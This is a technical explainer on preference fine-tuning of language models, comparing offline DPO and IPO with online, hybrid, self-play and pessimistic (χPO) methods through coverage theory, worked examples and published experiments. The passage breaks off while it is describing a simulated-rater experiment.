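# Self-play and online data in preference fine-tuning: when Nash-equilibrium and hybrid methods beat offline alignment

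## What separates offline, online, hybrid and self-play preference training?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It normally follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, and because choosing between two answers takes less skill than writing an ideal one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the later name.

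Offline training uses only a fixed set of responses that have already been compared. In online training, the model writes new responses as it learns, and a person or another model scores them. Hybrid training uses both stored comparisons and new responses. In self-play, the model's responses are compared with one another, and the goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

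### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain to a child why the sky is blue. The developer starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer samples two explanations from the reference policy, and a person picks one. The developer then adds the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$ to the dataset as one entry.

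People disagree with each other and with themselves, so the next step needs a model of how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance of a win by the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The formula also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A general preference model, meaning any table or function of pairwise win probabilities, allows cycles.

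Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how standard RLHF proceeds from here. The developer takes a copy of the fine-tuned model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and trains this reward model to give the recorded winners higher scores than the losers. Reinforcement learning then tunes the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

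The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalises drift from the reference policy through the reverse KL, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same responses, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. Without the penalty, the policy could move to responses unlike any that the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. It could also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats three steps. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts probability towards the better ones.

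This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. If the reference policy generates two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point, the best policy generates the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other with $\beta = 1$, 7.4 times as often with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. Computing the best policy's probabilities requires $Z(x)$, which makes them sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to list, so PPO has to approach the best policy by trial and error.

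### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Two responses to one prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves no separate reward model, the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss:

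$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reference policy gives each of the two sky explanations a probability of 0.10. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on ratios.) Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some updates, the policy gives the winner 0.20 and the loser 0.05, so the logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693. Multiplying their difference, 1.386, by $\beta$ gives 0.693. Since $\sigma(0.693)$ is two thirds, the loss has fallen to $-\log(2/3) = 0.405$.

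A policy that gave the winner 0.05 and the loser 0.0125 would have the same loss, because the winner would still be four times as likely as the loser. Both explanations would then be rarer than before training, and the lost probability would have gone to responses that nobody compared. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, points to a real example, a training run of a small model from the open Olmo family in which the gap between winners and losers widens while the winners' probability gradually falls.

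DPO has a second weakness, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out on small examples. If one response wins every recorded comparison against another, the Bradley-Terry model can match the record only with an infinite gap in score. The DPO optimum then gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Small samples make this common: a response that people would prefer 80% of the time may easily win all of its two or three recorded comparisons. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets the gap a finite target:

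$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

In the worked example, the target is 1 and the gap is 1.386, so the IPO loss is 0.149 and the next update narrows the gap, whereas a DPO update would keep widening it. IPO also has a different objective. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the loss comes from maximising the policy's win rate minus the same KL penalty, with the win rate measured against a fixed opponent, the policy that generated the stored responses. The derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model because win rates don't require an underlying score.

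### Two meanings of "online"

DPO and IPO are offline in their original form. "Online" can refer to adding online sampling, which draws responses from the current policy during training, or online labelling, which obtains new judgements of those responses from a person or model.

Standard RLHF with PPO has online sampling but no online labelling. The policy writes new responses throughout training, but the reward model that scores them has learned only from the stored comparisons. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that this is far from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a learner that tries something new receives the true reward for it. In RLHF, the learner receives an estimate based on the same pairs that an offline method uses.

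A developer who sends the fresh responses to human raters or a separate judge model adds information that the stored dataset lacks, and pays for every label. When such a method beats offline DPO, the gain may come entirely from the extra labels rather than the sampling. Researchers who compare online with offline training therefore have to state where the labels came from.

DPO itself can run online, because its loss can use pairs from any source. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline and online training with settings in between. A copy of the policy generates the responses, and the trainer refreshes this copy every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never refreshed. Values in between give semi-online training, in which the copy can generate all the responses for an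 interval in parallel. For chat prompts, an existing reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. Even the offline run learned from the starting model's own responses, which is a more favourable case than a dataset written by other models. On 500 mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%. Online DPO reached 58.7%, and refreshing the copy only every 100 updates did just as well, at 58.9%.

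Developers still use the forms that need fewer resources. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models of 2025 that used DPO, and says Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models with a variant of DPO on semi-online data. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering staff to use methods that can produce better models.

Hybrid methods use the stored pairs throughout training. Among them, HyPO, proposed by Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) in *The Importance of Online Data*, most cleanly isolates the role of sampling. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses them, unlabelled, only to estimate and penalise the reverse KL. Other hybrids label the new responses with a reward model or a new judge and train on old and new pairs together.

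Self-play compares a policy with itself instead of the fixed opponent used in IPO, so the opponent improves as training goes on. If this process converges, the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that minimising the IPO loss on online preference data is equivalent to finding such an equilibrium through self-play.

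| Method | Source of responses | Source of labels | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard RLHF) | Current policy | Reward model fitted to stored comparisons | Reward minus β times reverse KL |
| Offline DPO | Stored dataset | Stored judgements | The same optimum, reached through a loss on pairs |
| Online DPO | Current policy, at every update | Reward model, judge model or person | DPO loss on fresh pairs |
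| Semi-online DPO | Copy of the policy, refreshed every *s* updates | Reward model, judge model or person | DPO loss on recent pairs |
| Hybrid (HyPO) | Stored dataset and current policy | Stored judgements; none for fresh responses | DPO loss plus a reverse-KL penalty |
| Self-play | Current policy, against itself | Preference model or judge that compares responses | Nash equilibrium of the win probabilities |

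### What stored data can leave out

Offline training can correct a policy only through the responses in the dataset, so its success depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well those responses represent what the policy may come to write. Coverage depends on the ratio of the policy's probability of giving a response to the data source's probability of giving it, and is good if this ratio stays small for every response. When the policy often writes something that the data source almost never produced, coverage is poor and the stored labels are a weak guide to that response.

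Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, but the dataset compares only the first and the second. The IPO loss then constrains only the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities for those two responses. If the loss is lowest at a ratio of two to one, a policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 minimises it, but so does one with 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, which nearly always produces the response missing from the comparisons.

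The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish these policies, since the reverse KL from the uniform reference policy is 0.20 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. But the reverse KL is an average over the tuned policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from that policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual practice of sampling from the model in training, then looking up the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the same text. A hundred samples from the second policy would reveal the drift because about 97 of them would be the unjudged response, which never appears in the stored pairs. Reweighting stored responses to imitate the policy's samples fails for the same reason, since it cannot add a missing response. With three possible responses, one could deduce the missing probability by subtraction,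 but a language model has too many possible responses for that.

Forward KL swaps the roles of the policies and averages over the reference policy's responses, so stored samples from that policy are enough to estimate it. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it in an offline method for this reason. However, forward KL is large when the tuned policy gives low probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy, whereas reverse KL is large when the tuned policy gives high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

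### One objective, different models

In theory, none of this should separate DPO from reward-based training. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the two methods have the same optimum even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a best-fitting reward function exists. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved the equivalence for a finite dataset with any coverage, assuming that optimisation is exact and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.

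These proofs rest on idealised conditions. Song and colleagues point out that the usual argument for equivalence holds only if the reward implied by the DPO policy is accurate for every response, while training can at best make it accurate on average over the data. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when an implicit condition in the derivation fails, the optimal RLHF policy does not minimise the DPO loss.

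Online and offline training produce different models in experiments. In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison, using the IPO loss for both methods and one set of stored comparisons per task. At equal distance from the starting policy, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones on all four tasks. The offline policies were better at identifying which of two given responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses. Both methods relied on the same human judgements. Online training added only text that the model had written, scored by a second model trained on the same stored comparisons.

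## How well must a stored dataset cover the responses that matter?

Online policies may do better partly because online training depends less on coverage. Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO and IPO have a general guarantee only if the reference policy gives every possible response a reasonable probability. For online training with a reward model whose scores are bounded, good coverage near the reference policy is enough. Offline training can still improve on DPO. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduced χPO, a DPO variant whose guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that one hopes to match.

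### Global, KL-ball and single-policy coverage

Both papers assume that the stored responses come from the reference policy, so coverage compares a policy $\pi$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Global coverage is the strongest condition. It requires one constant to bound the ratio of their probabilities for every prompt, every response and every policy under consideration:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

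If the candidates include policies that always write the same response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

KL-ball coverage asks for such a bound only near the reference policy, where the reverse KL is at most some number $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$$

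Single-policy coverage asks for it only at the policy one wants to match, $\pi^*$:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_*$$

Huang and colleagues replace this maximum with the average ratio over the target policy's own responses, $C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so their version is easier to satisfy.

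Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A policy that always writes the third response is 100 times as likely to produce it as the reference policy, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 100. Within a reverse KL of 0.1 from the reference, a policy can raise the third response's probability only to about 8%, so $C_{\varepsilon}$ is about 8. If the target policy has probabilities of 0.80, 0.195 and 0.005, its largest ratio to the reference is 1.33 and its average ratio is 1.17. When the target policy lies inside the KL ball, each of these four constants is always at least as large as the next.

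### How DPO and IPO can fail

Song and colleagues judge a policy by $J(\pi)$, the usual RLHF objective with people's true reward $r^*$ in place of a learned one. Their proof generously assumes that the reward implied by a DPO policy has a small average squared error, at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, over the reference policy's responses. Even so, if global coverage fails, some policy satisfies this assumption and has $J = -\infty$.

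The proof uses only three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, all the true rewards are zero, and $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}} = 0.01$. The best policy is then the reference policy itself, with $J = 0$. Suppose another policy's implied rewards for the two known responses are both 0.1 too low. The squared error is 0.01, which is within the assumed limit. This policy gives each known response a probability of $0.5 \times e^{-0.1}$, or 45.2%. The other 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference policy never produces. The reverse KL therefore contains the term $0.095 \times \log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite. Since the rewards are bounded, the infinite loss in $J$ comes entirely from the KL penalty.

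The reverse KL is still infinite with a smaller squared error of 0.0001, even though only 1% of the probability leaks to the third response. The leak is also undetectable from the DPO loss, because the two known responses remain equally likely. Every comparison between them therefore has a loss of 0.693, the lowest average loss possible when people choose each response half the time.

For IPO, Song and colleagues make an even more favourable assumption, that the policy exactly minimises the loss on unlimited data. The result is the same, because the third response can again take any share of the probability without changing the loss. They conjecture that other offline pairwise losses fail in the same way.

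If global coverage does hold, DPO's loss of value has a limit:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}}\big)$$

The proof considers pairs with one response from the best policy and one from the trained policy. The loss of value is at most the average error in the implied reward difference on these pairs, but training controls the error only on pairs sampled from the reference policy. The mean squared error can be up to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$ times as large on the first kind of pair as on the second, with one factor of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for each response. Taking the square root bounds the loss of value by $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times the root mean squared error on the reference policy's pairs. That mean squared error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, so a coverage constant ten times as large requires a hundred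 times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee.

### Why bounded rewards help

Suppose instead that a developer trains a reward model whose scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, then tunes the policy to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL. The reference policy has a reverse KL of zero and an average score of at least $-R'$. No policy can have an average score above $R'$, so a policy can do as well as the reference policy on this objective only if its KL penalty is at most $2R'$. The tuned policy must therefore satisfy

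$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the reverse KL cannot exceed 4. Song and colleagues use this limit to replace global coverage with KL-ball coverage:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon} \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

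Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. For the same error, this bound is never worse than DPO's, because $C_{\varepsilon}$ cannot exceed $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. In the three-response example, the tuned policy gives the third response zero probability, because the optimal policy multiplies that response's reference probability, which is zero, by a finite number.

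Online sampling matters here because it lets the developer estimate the reverse KL, which takes no new preference labels.

### Does the argument carry over to real language models?

A language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability, so the zero in the counterexample is unrealistic. Global coverage then holds, but with a constant so large that the bound, though still valid, is useless. Song and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 53 tokens in one of their experiments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible 53-token strings. At least one must have a probability below $10^{-249}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ exceeds $10^{249}$ if the candidate policies include one that always writes that string.

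A useless upper bound doesn't prove that DPO will fail badly, though. If the reference policy gives the third response in the example a probability of $10^{-12}$ instead of zero, the same leak lowers $J$ by only about 2.3, while the theorem's upper bound on the loss would be on the order of $10^{11}$.

Another construction in the paper is more troubling, because it needs no zero probabilities. For example, the reference policy might write a certain response once in 100 million times, and DPO's implied reward might be 100 points too high for that response and exact for every other. The mean squared error would be only 0.0001, because the response is so rare. Yet with $\beta = 1$ and modest true rewards, the DPO policy would write this response almost every time. So an error that is small on average over the reference policy's responses can still determine what the tuned policy writes.

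The comparison depends heavily on capping the reward model's scores, which rules out a 100-point mistake. Song and colleagues assume this cap for reward-based training but not for DPO. They defend this on the practical grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, while DPO's implied rewards have no natural cap. They concede that reward-based training could fail on the three-response example if the learned reward for the third response were unbounded. They also prove that DPO would get the KL-ball guarantee if one could first discard every policy with a reverse KL above $2R'/\beta$. The theorem therefore separates methods by whether they control the reverse KL, which a direct method can also do. HyPO does this approximately by adding a reverse-KL penalty.

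A weakness of KL-ball coverage is that reverse KL is an average of log ratios, so it can be small even when a policy writes some responses far more often than the reference policy does. For example, a policy can give 1% of its probability to a response that it writes $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as often as the reference policy and still have a reverse KL of only about 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\varepsilon}$ can be exponentially large, but assume that it is reasonably small. They do not know whether online methods need KL-ball coverage, but they conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for methods that rely on reverse KL.

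All these definitions may be too strict in another respect, because they treat each response separately, whereas a neural network can generalise from one response to another. Suppose a model represents response B as halfway between A and C, and the reward is a linear function of this representation. If comparisons between A and B show how far B's reward is below A's, then C's reward must be the same distance below B's. Song and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, using comparisons only among the first 50 responses. The best response was outside that group, but both DPO and online training still raised its probability. In a second simulation, with no shared features, DPO increased the average probability of responses outside the data even though nothing in the data showed whether they were good. A real dataset's coverage therefore depends partly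 on the network, and ratios calculated separately for each response cannot measure this.

### Pessimism as a repair for offline training

Offline training may over-optimise because the dataset contains too little information to choose a good policy, or because the algorithm uses that information badly. Huang and colleagues show that the algorithm is often at fault and that pessimism, an old principle from offline reinforcement learning, can help. A pessimistic algorithm judges each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. A response that might be excellent but has little evidence behind it therefore ranks below one with good evidence that it is fairly good. Earlier pessimistic algorithms had single-policy guarantees, but they were impractical for language models or needed restrictive assumptions.

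χPO changes one function in the DPO loss. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, with $z_w$ for the winner and $z_l$ for the loser. Where DPO uses $\log z$, χPO uses $\phi(z) = z + \log z$:

$$L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)$$

The clip keeps the difference between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, where true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

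In the earlier sky example, the DPO loss was the same for a policy that gave the winner a probability of 0.20 and the loser 0.05 as for one that gave them 0.05 and 0.0125. The χPO loss is 0.212 for the first policy and 0.347 for the second, so χPO favours the policy that raises the winner's probability.

DPO's logarithm follows from a reverse KL penalty. The function $\phi$ follows in the same way from a penalty that adds the chi-squared divergence to reverse KL. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of $(z-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses. The average ratio $C^{\pi}$ equals one plus twice this divergence, so the chi-squared penalty in effect penalizes poor coverage.

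Chi-squared penalises rare responses far more heavily than reverse KL does. If a policy gives 10% probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples, that response adds 1.15 to the reverse KL but 10,000 to the average ratio.

The heavier penalty increases with the possible error in the learned rewards. If their root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $e$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their average error on another policy's responses to $e\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. This limit grows with the average ratio $C^{\pi}$, and so does the chi-squared penalty. Subtracting the penalty from a policy's estimated reward therefore gives a cautious estimate of its true value. Reverse KL isn't reliable for this purpose because it can stay small while the ratio becomes huge, as in the $10^{43}$ example.

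With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under reverse KL can multiply a response's probability by a factor on the order of $e^{20}$, or 485 million. Under the combined penalty, the largest factor is on the order of 21. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term only because a pure chi-squared penalty can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, which invalidates the derivation that removes the need for a separate reward model. Any positive weight on the KL term preserves the guarantee.

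### What χPO guarantees

The guarantee concerns average true reward, written $\bar r(\pi)$ here, with no KL penalty subtracted. For a suitable $\beta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\bar r(\pi^*) - \bar r(\pi_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}) \lesssim V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the difference between two implied rewards. The only coverage constant is the target policy's. The target can be any policy, including the reference policy, whose average ratio is 1. With enough data, χPO should therefore never end up much worse than the reference policy.

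A large $\beta$ makes training too cautious, which adds an error proportional to $\beta C^{\pi^*}$, while a small $\beta$ allows over-optimisation, which adds an error proportional to $1/(\beta n)$. The value that best balances these errors depends on the target's coverage, which the developer does not know, and Huang and colleagues have no method for finding it from the data. Choosing $\beta$ without knowing the coverage still gives a guarantee, but with $C^{\pi^*}$ squared inside the square root. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ can also be large, about 22,000 if rewards span five points. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which it is hard to infer the exact gap in reward from very one-sided comparisons.

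The assumption about $V_{\max}$ raises the more serious question, because it limits implied rewards even for responses missing from the data. In the three-response example with a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ for the third response, the leak leaves both the χPO and DPO losses at 0.693, because the two known responses still have equal ratios. But the leak raises the third response's probability by a factor of about $10^{11}$, so its implied reward under χPO is also about $10^{11}$. The assumption about $V_{\max}$ rules out the leak because this reward is far beyond any sensible limit. DPO takes the logarithm of the same factor, which gives an implied reward of only 25.

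Huang and colleagues say that developers can measure and control $V_{\max}$, for instance by clipping, but they concede in an appendix that restricting the policies this way may be impractical because it would require checking every pair of responses. Their alternative trains an explicit reward model with bounded scores, then uses PPO or a similar algorithm with a smoothed chi-squared penalty. This avoids $V_{\max}$ and needs no new preference labels, but PPO has to sample from the policy.

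### A case where DPO trusts the wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses and a dataset of $n$ comparisons. The reference policy produces response A half the time, B and C with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and D otherwise. The true reward is 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and a false one that swaps the rewards of B and C.

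With ten comparisons, there is about a 12% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the false one. The table shows the results with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
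| C | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods use the same false reward, but DPO puts nearly all the probability on C, which no comparison supports. It also lowers the probability of A and D, so every response in the data becomes less likely. χPO gives C some extra probability but still gives A enough to improve on the reference policy.

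A larger $\beta$ would fix DPO in this small case, raising its average true reward to 0.33 at $\beta = 0.5$. χPO's advantage grows with the amount of data. In a version with two prompts and $n$ comparisons, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall against a well-covered policy can shrink no faster than $1/\log n$, however one sets $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 halves $1/\log n$ and divides $1/\sqrt{n}$ by ten. The proof also covers DPO with an added supervised loss on the reference policy's responses, which other researchers had proposed as a form of pessimism.

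If PPO used the false reward, standard RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO here, since the two methods share an optimum. Sampling C many times would not expose the error unless somebody labelled the samples.

### Does pessimism help language models in practice?

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a one-billion-parameter model for one, two or four epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4o then compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs.

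| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training lasts longer or the penalty is weaker, which is when over-optimisation is most likely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO run. χPO also keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy than DPO does at the same $\beta$, so equal values of $\beta$ do not constrain the policy equally.

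χPO also received some extra tuning in the comparison. Huang and colleagues searched over two additional parameters for χPO, one of which softens $z$ to $z^{1/4}$, and they clipped extreme ratios to keep training stable. Judging by the settings they list, all but one of the χPO results in the table used the softened form. They say this form also has a single-policy guarantee, though with a slower rate.

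In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later tested χPO on a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B. They first used a summarisation task in which a reward model, rather than people, labelled the training pairs and judged the results. With a weak penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, χPO was the only existing remedy that avoided over-optimisation. DPO with an added supervised loss still deteriorated, as the theory of Huang and colleagues had suggested it might. The methods that failed performed best after 30–40% of the training data and then declined.

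Nguyen and colleagues also proposed a rival method, IS-DPO, which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $z_w z_l$, capped so that a few pairs don't dominate. In the sky example, the pair's weight is 1 under the policy that makes the winner more likely and 0.06 under the policy that makes both explanations rarer. Training on a pair therefore fades as its responses become unlikely, much as it would with early stopping. The weights still cannot supply a response that the dataset lacks. Nguyen and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that it helps, because the method makes no updates where it has no evidence.

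The results on general conversation were mixed, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch of training. Anthropic-HH is a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are chat benchmarks scored by a model.

| Method | Anthropic-HH win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
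| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

χPO did best on AlpacaEval 2.0 but trailed DPO on the other two measures. A better worst-case guarantee evidently does not ensure a better model at ordinary settings, where DPO may not be over-optimising much in the first place. Other theorists have nonetheless built on χPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends it to protect the privacy of the data and to withstand corrupted labels.

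Caution can also make responses worse. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which develops a fine-tuning method for managing online reviews, argues that DPO is already too conservative when the stored data are poor, because its penalty keeps the policy close to the source of those data. The two criticisms of DPO are compatible, because a KL penalty can limit how often a policy produces good responses that are rare under the reference policy, and still allow a large error on a rare response whose learned reward is too high.

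Pessimism solves only the second problem. In the four-response example, a policy that always writes B, the best response, has an average ratio of $2n$. This cancels the $n$ in the denominator of χPO's guarantee, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. When B is missing from the comparisons, the data are equally consistent with B being the best response or one of the worst, so no offline algorithm can determine which it is.

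## Does online training win when both sides start from the same labels?

Online training produced the better model in most experiments that gave online and offline methods the same labels. Yet an online method, like an offline one, cannot identify a good response missing from the stored comparisons if its reward model has learned only from them. The advantage of online training varied by task, and in one experiment offline training did better after the researchers flipped nearly half of the labels.

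### A simulated rater

A fair comparison needs a measure of quality that neither method can train on. For this, Tang and colleagues used a simulated rater, an 11-billion-parameter preference model trained on people's recorded choices. They relabelled every stored pair with this "golden" model and treated its judgements as the truth.

Both methods started from the relabelled pairs. The offline method applied the IPO loss to them directly. The online method first used them to train a proxy preference model. At each training step, the policy then generated two responses to a prompt, the proxy labelled one as preferred, and the same IPO loss was used to update the policy. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters, and neither method had access to the golden model during training.

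The four datasets were comparisons of Reddit post summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Chat Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. Before preference tuning, the policy was trained with supervised fine-tuning on both the winning and losing responses from all four. This gave offline training a favourable start, because the policy could already write responses like those in the datasets.

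Offline training also had the advantage of a wider search over settings. The online runs used a single configuration, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 4,000 updates, although earlier work had tuned that configuration for the summarisation task. The offline runs covered three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, the longer of which was 20,000 updates.

The golden model scored each policy by comparing its responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. The opponent had trained online against the golden model itself, so a 50% win rate would mean matching a policy trained on the ground-truth preferences. All the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment does not measure how well either method handles new prompts.

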